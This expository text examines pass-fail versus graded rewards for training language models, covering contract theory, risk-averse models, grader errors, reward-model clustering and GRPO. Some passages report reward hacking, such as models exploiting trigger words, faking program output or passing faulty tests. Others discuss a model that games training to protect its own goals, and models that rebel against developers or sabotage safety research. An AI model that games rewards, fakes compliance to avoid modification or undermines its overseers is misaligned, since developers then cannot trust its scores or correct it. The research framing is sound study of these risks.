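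Economists and computer scientists have studied agents who learn in this way. Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, consider a principal who deals with the same agent for T rounds and doesn't commit in advance to how she will act. They measure the quality of the agent's learning by his regret, which is how much more he would have earned with the best fixed rule in hindsight. Let U* be the principal's best payoff against an agent who always responds optimally. If the agent's total regret is Reg(T), the principal can guarantee herself an average payoff of at least

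U* − (a constant) × √(Reg(T)/T)

Many learning algorithms have a regret of order √T. Ignoring the constant, the shortfall is then 0.1 after 10,000 rounds and about 0.03 after a million. The shortfall shrinks slowly, and it adds to the gap, because U* already includes whatever the principal loses by not seeing the action. Its rate is also in the number of rounds, so it can't be compared with the theorems' rates in n.

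An imperfect learner can also be good for the principal. She can sometimes do much better than U* against a "mean-based" learner, who favors whichever action has worked best for him so far. But Lin and Chen prove that she can't do noticeably better than U* against an agent with low swap regret, meaning one who would have gained little by replacing every use of one action with another, such as being careful each time he was careless.

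Such a learner reacts late when the contract changes. Suppose careful work costs a worker $4 more per round than careless work, and the employer pays $6 more for it over 100 rounds. In his running totals, careful work is then $200 ahead. If she stops the extra pay, this lead shrinks by $4 a round, so he keeps being careful for another 50 rounds without it. The employer only breaks even in this example, because the $600 she paid equals the extra cost of 150 careful rounds, but the delay can be profitable for her when the worker has more actions to choose from. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (2024) studies principals who adjust contracts over time and finds that both sides can be better off when the agent learns naively, although the agent often ends up worse off.

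One standard mean-based algorithm, multiplicative weights, closely resembles the KL-penalized policy. After each round it multiplies the probability of every action by exp(ε × payoff), where ε is a small step size. With ε = 0.1 and constant payoffs, forty rounds multiply each probability by exp(4 × payoff) before rescaling, which is the factor for β = 0.25. But a language model's responses share parameters, so making one response more likely changes the probabilities of others, and the guarantees about regret don't automatically carry over. A developer whose rewards are free also gains nothing from savings on wages. The delay does carry over, because if she changes the reward halfway through training, the model starts from habits that the old reward produced.

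A model might also behave strategically during training without pursuing the reward for its own sake. *Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026) discusses models that understand their situation and have long-term goals. Such a model might give high-scoring responses to keep training from changing those goals. Like the economist's agent, it would be choosing its best response to an incentive, but its incentive would be to avoid modification rather than to earn pay. As long as it kept giving those responses, neither pass-fail nor graded scores would distinguish it from a model without this motive.

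### Models that read about a reward and choose

After training, a model can face a contract much as a worker does. Someone describes the reward in the prompt, and the model responds while its parameters stay fixed. The reward can be real money, and the model can turn it down. Whether the model is risk-averse in this setting is an empirical question.

Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested 54 models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and kept the 29 that were competent and consistent enough for their answers to be meaningful. They asked each model to advise someone who could take either a sure payment or a lottery ticket. When the prize was $10, 14 of the 29 scored the same as an agent who picks whichever option has the higher expected value. Fish and colleagues think models often treat such questions as mathematics problems.

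All 29 models were risk-averse with prizes from $1,000 to $1 billion. On average, they valued a lottery at about a third less than its expected payout. Given a choice between a certain $30,000 and a 1 percent chance of $10 million, which has an expected payout of $100,000, Claude Opus 5 recommended the sure payment and Grok 4.20 recommended the gamble.

These answers may not reveal much about how a model would treat its own pay, since the money in the questions belongs to the user. Models that were bolder about lotteries also didn't give bolder advice on real dilemmas that Fish and colleagues collected, such as whether to retrain for a new career. Models that described themselves as bolder in a questionnaire did give bolder advice on these dilemmas.

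Other studies disagree about how models compare with people. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that two models were more risk-averse than human participants. At small stakes, however, the models in Fish and colleagues' study were on average closer to risk-neutral than people were. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (Payne, 2025) found that how much risk a model accepts depends heavily on how the scenario is worded.

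In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), most models preferred a sure amount to a gamble with the same expected value, taking the gamble in 11 to 38 percent of trials. Their loss aversion was weak. They weighed a loss an estimated 0.9 to 1.6 times as heavily as an equal gain, while people typically weigh it about twice as heavily. Herweg and colleagues' argument for binary pay rests on loss aversion, so it would apply less strongly to these models than to people.

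A model that knows the scheme may still fail to respond to it sensibly. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) gave six models hard science questions and told them how each answer would score. Under one rule, a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so the best choice was always to refuse. The models refused only 6 to 42 percent of the time. When offered the same payoffs as a gamble, with no question to answer, they refused 93 to 99 percent of the time. The models could work out the best response, but mostly failed to when they also had a problem to solve. These models date from 2024, and Fish and colleagues find that more capable models have more consistent risk preferences, so current models may well do better.

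#### Training models to dislike risk

Thornley and MacAskill want developers to make models risk-averse on purpose. They are worried about a model with goals of its own that considers rebelling against its developers. If it were risk-neutral in resources such as money and computing power, and thought that a rebellion had a 50 percent chance of winning it the universe, nobody could afford to outbid that prospect. They propose to train models towards the utility function

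u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is the model's wealth in dollars. It has the same form as the one in Frick and colleagues' numerical example. Since utility can't exceed 1, even the universe is worth only 1. A 50 percent chance of it is worth 0.5, and a 51 percent chance of being paid $394 is worth slightly more. Too much risk aversion would be a problem as well, because the model might then steal a small sum that it was almost sure to get away with instead of working for a larger but less certain payment.

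The proposal doesn't require a risk-averse training objective. A developer can give a reward of 1 whenever the model chooses a sure $40 over a coin flip for $100, and maximize the average reward as usual. The finished model would be risk-averse about money even though the training objective is risk-neutral about reward.

This has worked only partly in early experiments. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on low-stakes gambles and then tested it on astronomically high-stakes ones. The model chose the safe option about 2 percent of the time before training and around 70 percent after training with the two best methods, which the researchers consider too low for a reliable safeguard.

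In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) described a risk-averse character and trained four models to behave as if that description were always in their prompt. They then tested the models with questions in different formats, such as ones that hid the decision inside a larger task. On the two Qwen models, the best version of this character training produced the intended choice 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for models trained on worked examples of gambles. On the two Gemma models, training on examples did as well or better, and the larger Gemma model became too cautious when a gamble was only slightly worth taking. The training also unintentionally strengthened all four models' preference for immediate rewards.

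If such training succeeded, the employer's surcharge for risk would return. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying models real money during reinforcement learning, in such a way that the model's expected utility rises in a straight line with its expected reward. For a reward R between 0 and 1, one payment rule that does this is

payment = −100 × ln(1 − R/2)

The developer pays the model nothing for a reward of 0, $28.77 for a reward of 0.5 and $69.31 for a reward of 1. These payments make the model indifferent between a certain 0.5 and an even chance of 0 or 1, which also have equal value under the training objective. But the gamble costs the developer $34.66 on average, about $6 more than the certain reward.

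The effect of a model's risk aversion depends on the size of the payments. Thornley and MacAskill calculate that $394 today is equivalent to a wage of about ten cents a day. To a model with their utility function, a coin flip between nothing and 20 cents is worth only 0.005 cents less than a certain ten cents. The model is practically risk-neutral at that scale, so whether its daily pay is binary or linear makes almost no difference. But a coin flip between nothing and $788, which pays $394 on average, is worth only about $69 to the model.

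For tasks that are hard to evaluate, such as AI safety research, Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying the model a lump sum later, once people can judge the work. A large payment would then depend on an uncertain verdict, so the form of the contract could matter a great deal. A lenient pass mark would suit a model that either does the research properly or sabotages it. If the model could hold back a little effort at a time, Liu and colleagues' result would favor linear pay, provided the evaluators had enough independent evidence about the work.

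## Errors a model can learn to exploit

In the earlier comparison of training rewards, the grader ran twenty tests on each response and its mistakes were all random, so the same careless response might pass once and fail the next time. Many real grading mistakes repeat instead. A reward model that overrates a flattering answer will overrate it every time, and training can make such answers more common. Such mistakes can give binary rewards an advantage even when nobody dislikes risk, but they also make a lenient pass mark dangerous.

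### Fresh, persistent and shared error

Fresh error is noise that changes each time the grader scores a response. For example, a language model acting as a judge might rate an answer 6 on one reading and 8 on the next. Persistent error is a fixed function of the response, so the same answer always gets the same undeserved points. Shared error is common to several signals, and it can be fresh or persistent. For example, if none of the fifty tests of a patch covers the input that triggers a bug, they all miss the bug every time they run.

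Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026), in *ODRPO*, measured fresh error by having a small model write eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts and a larger model rate every response 16 times on a scale from 1 to 10. They then compared the 16 rankings these ratings produced for each set of eight. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings agree and close to 0 when they are unrelated, had a median of 0.614. For some responses, the ratings had a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. Some of the disagreement in rankings may only mean that the eight responses were about equally good, since a little noise is then enough to reorder them. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, studied persistent error in five high-quality reward models and found biases related to length, flattery, overconfidence, the writing style of particular models and the order of answers.

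Fresh error with a mean of zero averages out of a graded reward. Under a binary reward, as in the twenty-test example, it only shrinks the difference in average reward between good and bad responses to J = 1 − f − q, where f and q are the rates of false negatives and false positives. The developer can scale this difference back up as long as J is positive. Fresh error also makes a binary reward behave more like a graded one, because the average reward then rises gradually with quality. If the pass mark is 0.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, a response with a true score of 0.45 passes 31 percent of the time and one with a true score of 0.55 passes 69 percent. *ReDit* (2025) reports that deliberately adding small random amounts to discrete rewards sped up training on grade-school mathematics problems.

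*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic graders and concludes that random errors mostly slow learning. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on Python problems and corrupted its rewards at random. Its accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of that of a model trained with clean rewards at noise rates up to 20 percent, and within about two points at 30 percent, though the confidence intervals allow for larger losses.

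Some models tolerate much less noise than the theory predicts. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Lv and colleagues, who flipped the rewards for a fixed share of questions. With 40 percent flipped, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72 percent on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 76 percent without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30 percent, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Random errors can also lower final accuracy when there is a KL penalty, because they shrink the reward but not the penalty.

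Persistent error doesn't average out, because it is part of a response's average reward. A graded reward passes all of this error on to the policy. A binary reward removes any error too small to move the score across the pass mark, but a bad response that error pushes over the mark earns as much as a good one.

### A worked illustration

The following calculation uses simple assumptions and is not a published theorem. Each response is either good (true score 1) or bad (true score 0). The developer averages n signals about each response. Each signal has a persistent error that is independent of the other signals' errors and normally distributed across responses, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ = 0.5. The KL penalty has strength β = 0.1, and training reaches the policy described earlier, which multiplies the probability of each response by exp(reward/β) and rescales.

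With 25 signals, the error in the average has a standard deviation of 0.5/√25 = 0.1. Under the graded reward, a good response with an error of +0.1 becomes e ≈ 2.7 times as common, relative to where it started, as a good response with no error. Training therefore shifts the policy towards good responses that the signals happen to overrate. For normal errors, the resulting drift among good responses is

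σ²/(2β²n) = 0.25/(2 × 0.01 × 25) = 0.5 nats

where a nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural. Training would cause the same drift if it eliminated 39 percent of the good responses and left the others in their original proportions.

A pass mark of 0.5 is five standard deviations from both true scores, so it fails only about 3 in every 10 million good responses, and the drift among good responses almost disappears.

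As n grows, the drift under graded rewards falls like 1/n, while the share of responses that the pass mark misclassifies falls roughly like e^(−n/2). This resembles the contrast in Frick and colleagues' theorem, but here variation among equally good responses harms the developer by causing unwanted drift rather than by requiring compensation for risk. Pass-fail rewards can therefore have an advantage here too, even without risk aversion.

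The lenient mark doesn't carry over. The table gives the results for 25 signals. The gain in odds is the factor by which training multiplies the ratio of good to bad responses.

| Reward | Good responses that fail | Bad responses that pass | Gain in odds | Drift among good responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | – | – | 22,000 | 0.5 nats |
| Pass mark 0.05 | almost none | 31% | 3.2 | almost none |
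| Pass mark 0.5 | 0.00003% | 0.00003% | 21,900 | almost none |
| Pass mark 0.95 | 31% | almost none | 15,200 | 0.37 nats |

With a pass mark of 0.05, about 31 percent of bad responses pass every time they come up, so training makes them more common along with the good ones. The odds of a good response can't rise by more than a factor of 1/0.31, or about 3, however weak the KL penalty is. If the errors were drawn anew each time a response was graded, the same mark would raise the odds about a thousandfold, because every bad response would earn 0.31 on average and every good one 1. A model can learn which bad responses pass, whereas an idle worker who passes a lenient test by luck can't arrange to be lucky again.

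A strict pass mark does much less harm here. With a mark of 0.95, training loses a third of the good responses, but almost none of the responses that pass are bad. The main harm in this illustration comes from false positives, whereas in contracts with rich data and fines it comes from false negatives.

The graded reward does well on the odds in this table only because good and bad responses have equally large errors, which cancel out of the ratio. Suppose instead that the signals are less reliable for bad responses, so that the error in their average has a standard deviation of 0.5, while for good ones it is still 0.1. The most overrated bad responses would then score far above 1. Under the graded reward, training would multiply the odds of a good response by 0.14, making good responses rarer than before. A pass mark of 0.5 would let 16 percent of bad responses through but still raise the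 odds by a factor of 6, because no response can earn more than 1. (Training might not get that far in practice, since the most overrated responses are very rare at the start and may never appear in the samples.)

### Experiments with errors planted in the grader

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested persistent grader errors in both directions. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task a program can always solve correctly, and built specific mistakes into the grader.

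One grader rejected correct answers written in a common mathematical format. The models learned the arithmetic later because they first had to stop using that format, but they reached almost the same accuracy as with a perfect grader. Random grading errors caused a similar delay.

False positives did lasting damage. One grader accepted any answer whose relative error was below a fixed threshold, in effect a lenient pass mark. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the models still gave. Almost all responses then earned the full reward, so the models had little left to learn from, and their accuracy stopped improving well below the level they reached with the perfect grader.

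Other graders accepted any response that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy leveled off at 64.3 percent, according to Gupta and Joshi's summary of the results. Accuracy fell to 0.6 percent when the word was "python", compared with 85.6 percent under the perfect grader. Models trained with the "Certainly" grader opened with the word and mostly continued with sound arithmetic, while those trained with the "python" grader wrote what looked like a program and made up its output.

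The grader's overall error rate at the start of training didn't predict these outcomes. A collapse could follow even when the grader initially accepted very few wrong answers. In one comparison, a grader that erred on only one side of the correct answer caused a collapse, while one that erred on both sides, and so more often, caused only a plateau. A better predictor was the trigger's initial frequency multiplied by the extra reward it brought. Models didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

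The illustration above does not include errors that a model can learn to exploit. Each response in it has its own independent error, so no single habit makes thousands of bad responses pass at once.

### How many signals there really are

Errors that several signals share make the data poorer than n suggests. If the errors of any two signals have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

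σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

and n signals are worth as much as n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, 25 signals are worth about 4.3, and no number of signals is worth more than 5.

Errors in panels of language-model judges have correlations of about this size. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2. Choosing judges from different model families or varying the prompt style didn't remove the shared errors.

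In the illustration, with a correlation of 0.2, the graded drift never falls below 2.5 nats, as much as if training kept only one good response in twelve. The pass mark at 0.5 always misjudges about 1.3 percent of both good and bad responses, so the odds of a good response can rise at most about 78-fold. If the errors are equally large in both groups, the graded reward still raises the odds 22,000-fold. Starting from an even mix of good and bad responses, the developer then has to choose between a binary reward that leaves a little over 1 percent of responses bad and a graded reward that removes almost all the bad responses but greatly narrows the range of good ones.

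Software tests have the same problem. Gupta and Joshi report that on 28.5 percent of a sample of SWE-bench tasks, an automated attacker given several attempts found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Rerunning the same tests wouldn't catch these patches, but new tests that cover other inputs can. Expanding the tests 80-fold in an older set of programming problems lowered models' measured success rates by as much as 19 to 29 percent.

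### Merging scores that differ only by error

*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes removing persistent error by giving equal rewards to responses that are probably equally good. Its example is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, are both correct answers. A widely used reward model, Skywork V1, scored Djokovic at −1.3 and Farah at −19.3. It scored Jack Sock, who won nothing that year, at −18.8, slightly above Farah.

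The researchers call a reward model oversensitive if it gives different scores to equally good responses. They define two measures, each with a tolerance ε below which a difference in score counts as a tie:

discriminative ability = the probability that the better of two unequal responses scores more than ε higher

specificity = the probability that two equally good responses score within ε of each other

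On the Wimbledon prompt with a tolerance of 3, Skywork V1 has a discriminative ability of 83 percent and a specificity of 25 percent. Most benchmarks for reward models test only discriminative ability, because they assume one response is always better.

The main theorem concerns responses of two qualities, one unit of reward apart, with errors spread evenly between −½ and +½. The two groups of scores then never overlap, so a pass mark halfway between them is perfect on both measures. For the raw scores,

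discriminative ability = 1 − ε²/2

specificity = ε(2 − ε)

average of the two = ½ + ε − ¾ε²

The average is highest, at 5/6, when the tolerance ε is ⅔. A larger tolerance hides real differences, while a smaller one lets errors count as differences.

The 5/6 limit depends on errors that exactly fill the space between the two groups. If the errors ranged only from −0.1 to +0.1, scores within a group would differ by at most 0.2 and scores from different groups by at least 0.8. The raw scores would then also be perfect at any tolerance between 0.2 and 0.8. The researchers also prove that, with normally distributed errors, the midpoint pass mark beats the raw scores at every tolerance below 1, though sometimes only slightly. When the two groups are two standard deviations apart, for example, the pass mark averages 72 percent and the raw scores at most 68 percent.

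#### Clustering by dropout

In practice the developer doesn't know where the groups begin and end. The method estimates this with dropout, which randomly switches off a small share of a neural network's units, here 2 percent. The reward model scores each response four times with different units switched off, and the method uses the spread of the scores to estimate the model's uncertainty. The algorithm then calculates the probability that the true rewards of two responses differ by less than a chosen amount Δ. It puts responses in the same cluster only if this probability is high enough for every pair in the cluster. The lowest cluster gets the lowest whole number, the next gets one more, and so on.

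Suppose Δ is 10, the required probability is 80 percent, and dropout gives every score a standard deviation of 2. Skywork V1 gives Djokovic a score of −1.3 and Hsieh Su-wei, a winner of the women's doubles, −8.2. The probability that their true rewards lie within 10 of each other is 86 percent, so the two answers can share a cluster. Juan Sebastián Cabal, Farah's partner, scored −15.4. The probability for him and Djokovic is only 7 percent, so the algorithm would keep their answers apart even though both are correct.

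The clustered reward usually has more than two levels, so it is coarsely graded rather than binary. Dropout can't reveal an error that all versions of the network share. If the model gives long answers higher scores whichever units are off, the four scores will agree.

#### What clustering did in the experiments

The researchers first tested four reward models on prompts with several correct answers. The table gives the average of discriminative ability and specificity, in percent, for the raw scores, a binary reward that passes the better-scoring half, and the clusters. The last two columns give the benchmark's own score.

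| Reward model | Raw | Binary, split at the median | Clustered | Benchmark score, raw | Benchmark score, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 70.8 | 64.0 | 74.9 | 80.2 | 69.8 |
| Skywork V2 | 71.7 | 63.7 | 73.2 | 71.4 | 56.7 |
| GRM | 69.2 | 62.9 | 80.6 | 67.7 | 45.1 |
| ArmoRM | 64.4 | 62.2 | 70.7 | 49.4 | 43.7 |

Clustering does best on the measure the researchers designed, but worse than the raw scores on the benchmark's own measure. The benchmark gives most of its weight to whether every correct answer outscores every incorrect one, and a cluster that contains both kinds breaks that condition. The median split does worse than the raw scores even on the researchers' measure. It passes half of the answers whether one or six are correct, so a badly placed pass mark can do more harm than the errors it removes. Averaging the four dropout scores didn't reliably help either,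 which is expected if the error is persistent.

In the second experiment, the researchers planted a bias in the reward models' training data. The preferred response in each pair usually followed the user's instructions better, but in 10 or 20 percent of pairs the two were equally correct and the preferred one only hedged more, with words like "possibly" and "maybe". The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each reward model, with three runs per setting. Policies trained on the raw scores first became better at following instructions and then got worse. With 20 percent biased pairs, they also hedged heavily. Clustering kept the hedging moderate and preserved accuracy. Trimming extreme scores worked well with 10 percent biased pairs but failed badly with 20 percent.

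The last experiment used the four existing reward models, two strengths of KL penalty and three runs per setting. The researchers tested the resulting policies on instructions, grade-school mathematics and harder mathematics. Clustering beat the raw scores by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons, and there was no clear difference in the other 14. On the harder mathematics problems, training with the GRM reward model and a weak penalty lowered accuracy from 47.2 percent to 39.5 percent with raw scores, but only to 45.9 percent with clusters. With so few runs, a comparison can show "no clear difference" even when one run fails. In one such comparison, the average was 51.6 percent with raw scores but 33.4 percent with clusters, because one of the three clustered runs broke down.

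#### Does quality come in a few classes?

The argument for merging scores assumes that responses fall into a limited number of equally good groups. Viswanathan and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that people can perceive only so many differences. Their training results are a weak test of it, because an answer to a mathematics problem is either right or wrong and a response either follows an instruction or doesn't. Half the training prompts were open-ended conversations, but none of the three tests measured the quality of open-ended answers.

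People also disagree about which answers are equally good. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted the causes of disagreement between annotators into ten categories. Some disagreements came from mistakes, but others came from vague prompts or different tastes in style. If one user wants a short answer and another wants a thorough one, a reward model that scores the thorough answer higher is biased by the first user's standard and accurate by the second's.

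### Telling excellent answers from great ones

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines over-optimization, in which a policy's score keeps rising while its true quality falls. The researchers trace this to a reward that can't rank the best responses correctly. They argue for finer distinctions, whereas Viswanathan and colleagues argue for fewer.

Their theorem assumes that true quality varies continuously and is evenly spread between 0 and 1 under the starting policy. The reward is a function of true quality with the same even spread, but it may rank responses in the wrong order. The KL-penalized policy drifts equally far from the starting policy whatever the function is. With β = 0.1, it gives a response with reward 0.9 about 55 times the weight of one with reward 0.5, relative to their starting probabilities.

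A correct ranking gives the trained policy an average quality of 0.900 at this β. The average is still 0.898 if the reward reverses the order of the worse half of responses, but it drops to 0.595 if the reward reverses the better half. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a reward which ranks only the top 10 percent correctly can come close to the ideal result at moderate levels of drift.

Under these assumptions, a binary reward achieves less than an accurate graded reward for the same drift. At a drift of 1.3 nats, the graded reward reaches 0.900, while a pass mark that admits the best 27 percent of responses reaches only 0.864 because it rewards all of those responses equally.

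To test the idea, the researchers used rubrics, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that a response meets. This makes it graded, but two strong responses can still easily tie. When they did, GPT-4.1 compared them and added criteria to separate them. In a medical rubric, for instance, it added a requirement to mention urgent imaging. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on rubrics refined in different ways and had GPT-4.1 compare the trained model's answers with those of a stronger model, Qwen3-8B.

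| Rubrics | Wins, general prompts | Wins, health | Wins, finance | Accuracy on stronger responses | Accuracy on weaker responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrefined | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One pair of good responses | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One pair of great responses | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four pairs of great responses | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
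| Four diverse pairs of great responses | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

The accuracy columns show how often a rubric's ranking of two responses matched GPT-4.1's, with ties counted as wrong. Refining the rubrics with pairs of great responses improved them mainly where accuracy matters according to the theory. In longer training runs, policies trained with unrefined rubrics peaked early and then declined, while those trained with the most refined rubrics held their level until late in training. GPT-4.1 deliberately served as both the writer of the criteria and the judge of the results. This isolates the effect of refinement but makes the win rates less informative about quality in general. The score also rose from 0.300 to 0.351 on HealthBench, whose criteria come from medical experts.

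The two theories conflict less than their recommendations do. Zhang and colleagues treat the reward as a function of true quality, so equally good responses always get equal scores, and the error that clustering is meant to remove never arises in their model. Viswanathan and colleagues leave out differences in quality within a group. A developer deciding whether to merge two scores needs to know whether the error or the difference in quality is larger.

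Suppose the good responses in the earlier illustration vary in true quality with a standard deviation of τ, independently of an error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The graded reward then raises their average quality by τ²/β and causes a drift of (τ² + 0.1²)/(2β²). If τ is 0.1, quality rises by 0.1 for a drift of 1 nat, half of which is due to error. If τ is 0.02, quality rises by 0.004 for a drift of 0.52 nats, so merging the scores loses almost no quality.

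### Splitting a rating into pass marks

Patel and colleagues' method, ODRPO, treats every level of a rating as a separate pass mark. A response rated 6 out of 10 passes the marks from 1 to 6 and fails those from 7 to 10. The number of passes equals the rating, so splitting the rating this way would change nothing without further processing.

The difference comes from rescaling. GRPO, a common training algorithm, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. One outlier rating inflates that standard deviation and reduces how much all the other responses affect training. ODRPO rescales separately at each pass mark and adds up the results. Its most successful version gives more weight to marks that about half of the group passes and less to marks below the group's median.

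In this example, a judge rates eight responses, four of which deserve a 5 and four a 6, but misrates one of the 6s. The table shows the push for each response, with ODRPO's pushes scaled to the same overall size as GRPO's.

| Response | Misrated as 1: GRPO | Misrated as 1: ODRPO | Misrated as 10: GRPO | Misrated as 10: ODRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each 5 | +0.08 | −0.23 | −0.63 | −0.66 |
| Each other 6 | +0.73 | +1.02 | 0 | +0.04 |
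| The misrated 6 | −2.52 | −2.15 | +2.53 | +2.50 |

ODRPO preserves more of the difference between responses rated 5 and those rated 6 when the judge rates another response far too low, but it gives almost no protection when the judge rates one far too high. This is because the only response to pass the top marks is strongly reinforced at each of them.

Patel and colleagues trained two models with GRPO and with MaxRL, an algorithm that divides by the group's average reward instead of its standard deviation. The best version of ODRPO raised the average score on three tests by a relative 1.5 to 3.3 percent. The largest single gain was on a test of factual accuracy, from 0.142 to 0.163, while one instruction-following score fell from 0.661 to 0.644. The researchers give no range over repeated runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

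They also had the judge rate each response up to 32 times and used the most common rating, which removes much of the fresh error. With MaxRL, the trained model won 53.2 percent of comparisons against its untrained version when the judge gave one rating, and 54.6 percent when it gave 16. With ODRPO, it won 57.2 percent with one rating and 59.8 percent with 32. If ODRPO worked mainly by limiting fresh error, its lead should have shrunk as the ratings became more reliable. It didn't, so the gain may come largely from the extra weight on marks that the model is just learning to pass.

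ODRPO has a theoretical advantage too. Patel and colleagues show that GRPO and MaxRL, applied to ratings with three levels, need not follow the gradient of any fixed objective. With GRPO's rescaling at each mark and large groups, ODRPO instead maximizes

(2/π) × Σ arcsin √Pₖ

where Pₖ is the probability of a rating of at least k. The median-based weights and the final rescaling used in the experiments both break this property, as the researchers acknowledge.

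Splitting the rating doesn't remove persistent error. If a judge always scores long answers two points too high, those answers pass two extra marks every time, and the policy can learn to write long answers under ODRPO just as it can under GRPO.

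## How much a model can learn from pass or fail

Even when a grader judges every response correctly, the model can learn nothing, as in the earlier example where all sixteen programs failed. How often this happens depends on the share of responses that pass, and therefore on the pass mark.

### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, gives each response in a group of G the push described earlier:

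push = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Under a pass-fail reward, the pushes depend only on how many responses pass. If the share that passes is s, each pass gets +√((1 − s)/s) and each failure gets −√(s/(1 − s)). For a group of eight:

| Passes out of 8 | Push for each pass | Push for each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
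| 8 | 0 | – |

The rarer result gets the larger push, and a uniform group, in which all responses get the same reward, gets none.

The division also cancels the scale of the rewards, so a small difference in graded rewards can count as much as a large one. Suppose seven patches pass 49 of 50 tests and the eighth passes all 50. Under a pass-rate reward, the eighth gets a push of +2.65, the same as if the other seven had scored zero. If the test those seven failed was faulty, GRPO gives that error as much weight as the difference between passing every test and passing none.

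*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares three popular algorithms by how they treat the group's standard deviation. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO doesn't, and DAPO discards groups in which it is zero. Other things being equal, a group with one pass in eight moves the model 66 percent as far as an evenly split group with the division, and 44 percent as far without it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the reduced weight on hard questions with only a few correct answers as a drawback of dropping the division.

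### How many groups teach anything

If each response passes with probability p, independently of the others, the share of groups that contain both passes and failures is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Pass rate | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 5% or 95% | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 10% or 90% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | almost all | almost all |

Larger groups help, but they take more work to sample. At a pass rate of 1 percent, going from 8 responses to 64 takes eight times as much work and makes a group about six times as likely to be informative. Discarding groups whose responses all pass or all fail also adds work, since a developer using groups of eight would have to sample about thirteen groups for each one she kept.

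The pass rate in the formula is the rate on a single prompt. A model that passes half the time overall may pass 99 percent of the time on half of the prompts and 1 percent on the rest. Only 8 percent of its groups would then be informative, compared with 99 percent if it passed half the time on every prompt.

### Why the pass mark may have to move

Suppose the scores of a weak model's solutions to a problem are normally distributed, with a mean of 30 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. With a pass mark of 50, about 2 percent of solutions pass, and only 17 percent of groups of eight are informative. With a pass mark of 30, half of them pass and almost every group is informative. Once training has raised the mean to 50, half of the solutions pass at a mark of 50, and almost every group is informative there. At a mark of 30, 98 percent now pass, so the model learns little from that mark.

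Training stalled this way under the lenient grader in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiment. The program sampled only four responses per problem, so once almost every response passed, most groups of four must have contained only passes.

A developer might therefore start with a lenient pass mark and raise it as the model improves. Frick and colleagues' pass mark instead falls towards the deviation's average score as n grows, whether or not the worker improves.

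Leniency helps a weak model only if the responses that pass are better than those that fail. In the earlier example of a grader with twenty tests, a pass mark of twelve lets a quarter of careless responses pass by luck. If the model answers carefully 1 percent of the time, 91 percent of groups of eight contain both passes and failures, but only about one pass in 26 comes from a careful response. With a pass mark of fifteen, only 22 percent of groups contain both, but about one pass in three comes from a careful response. So leniency is useful when it passes near misses that are steps towards a correct solution, and much less useful when it passes lucky responses.

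Setting the mark at each group's median would give nearly every group both passes and fails, but like the median split described earlier, it would separate responses even when they are equally good. A safer way to keep the pass rate near the middle may be to leave the mark alone and replace problems the model has mastered with harder ones.

### Reward variance and learning speed

Under a pass-fail reward, the variance of a model's scores on a prompt is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50 percent and 0.01 at 1 percent. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* shows how such variance limits training speed for any reward, binary or graded. If V is the average variance under the starting policy, the time needed to raise the expected true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

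V^(−1/3)

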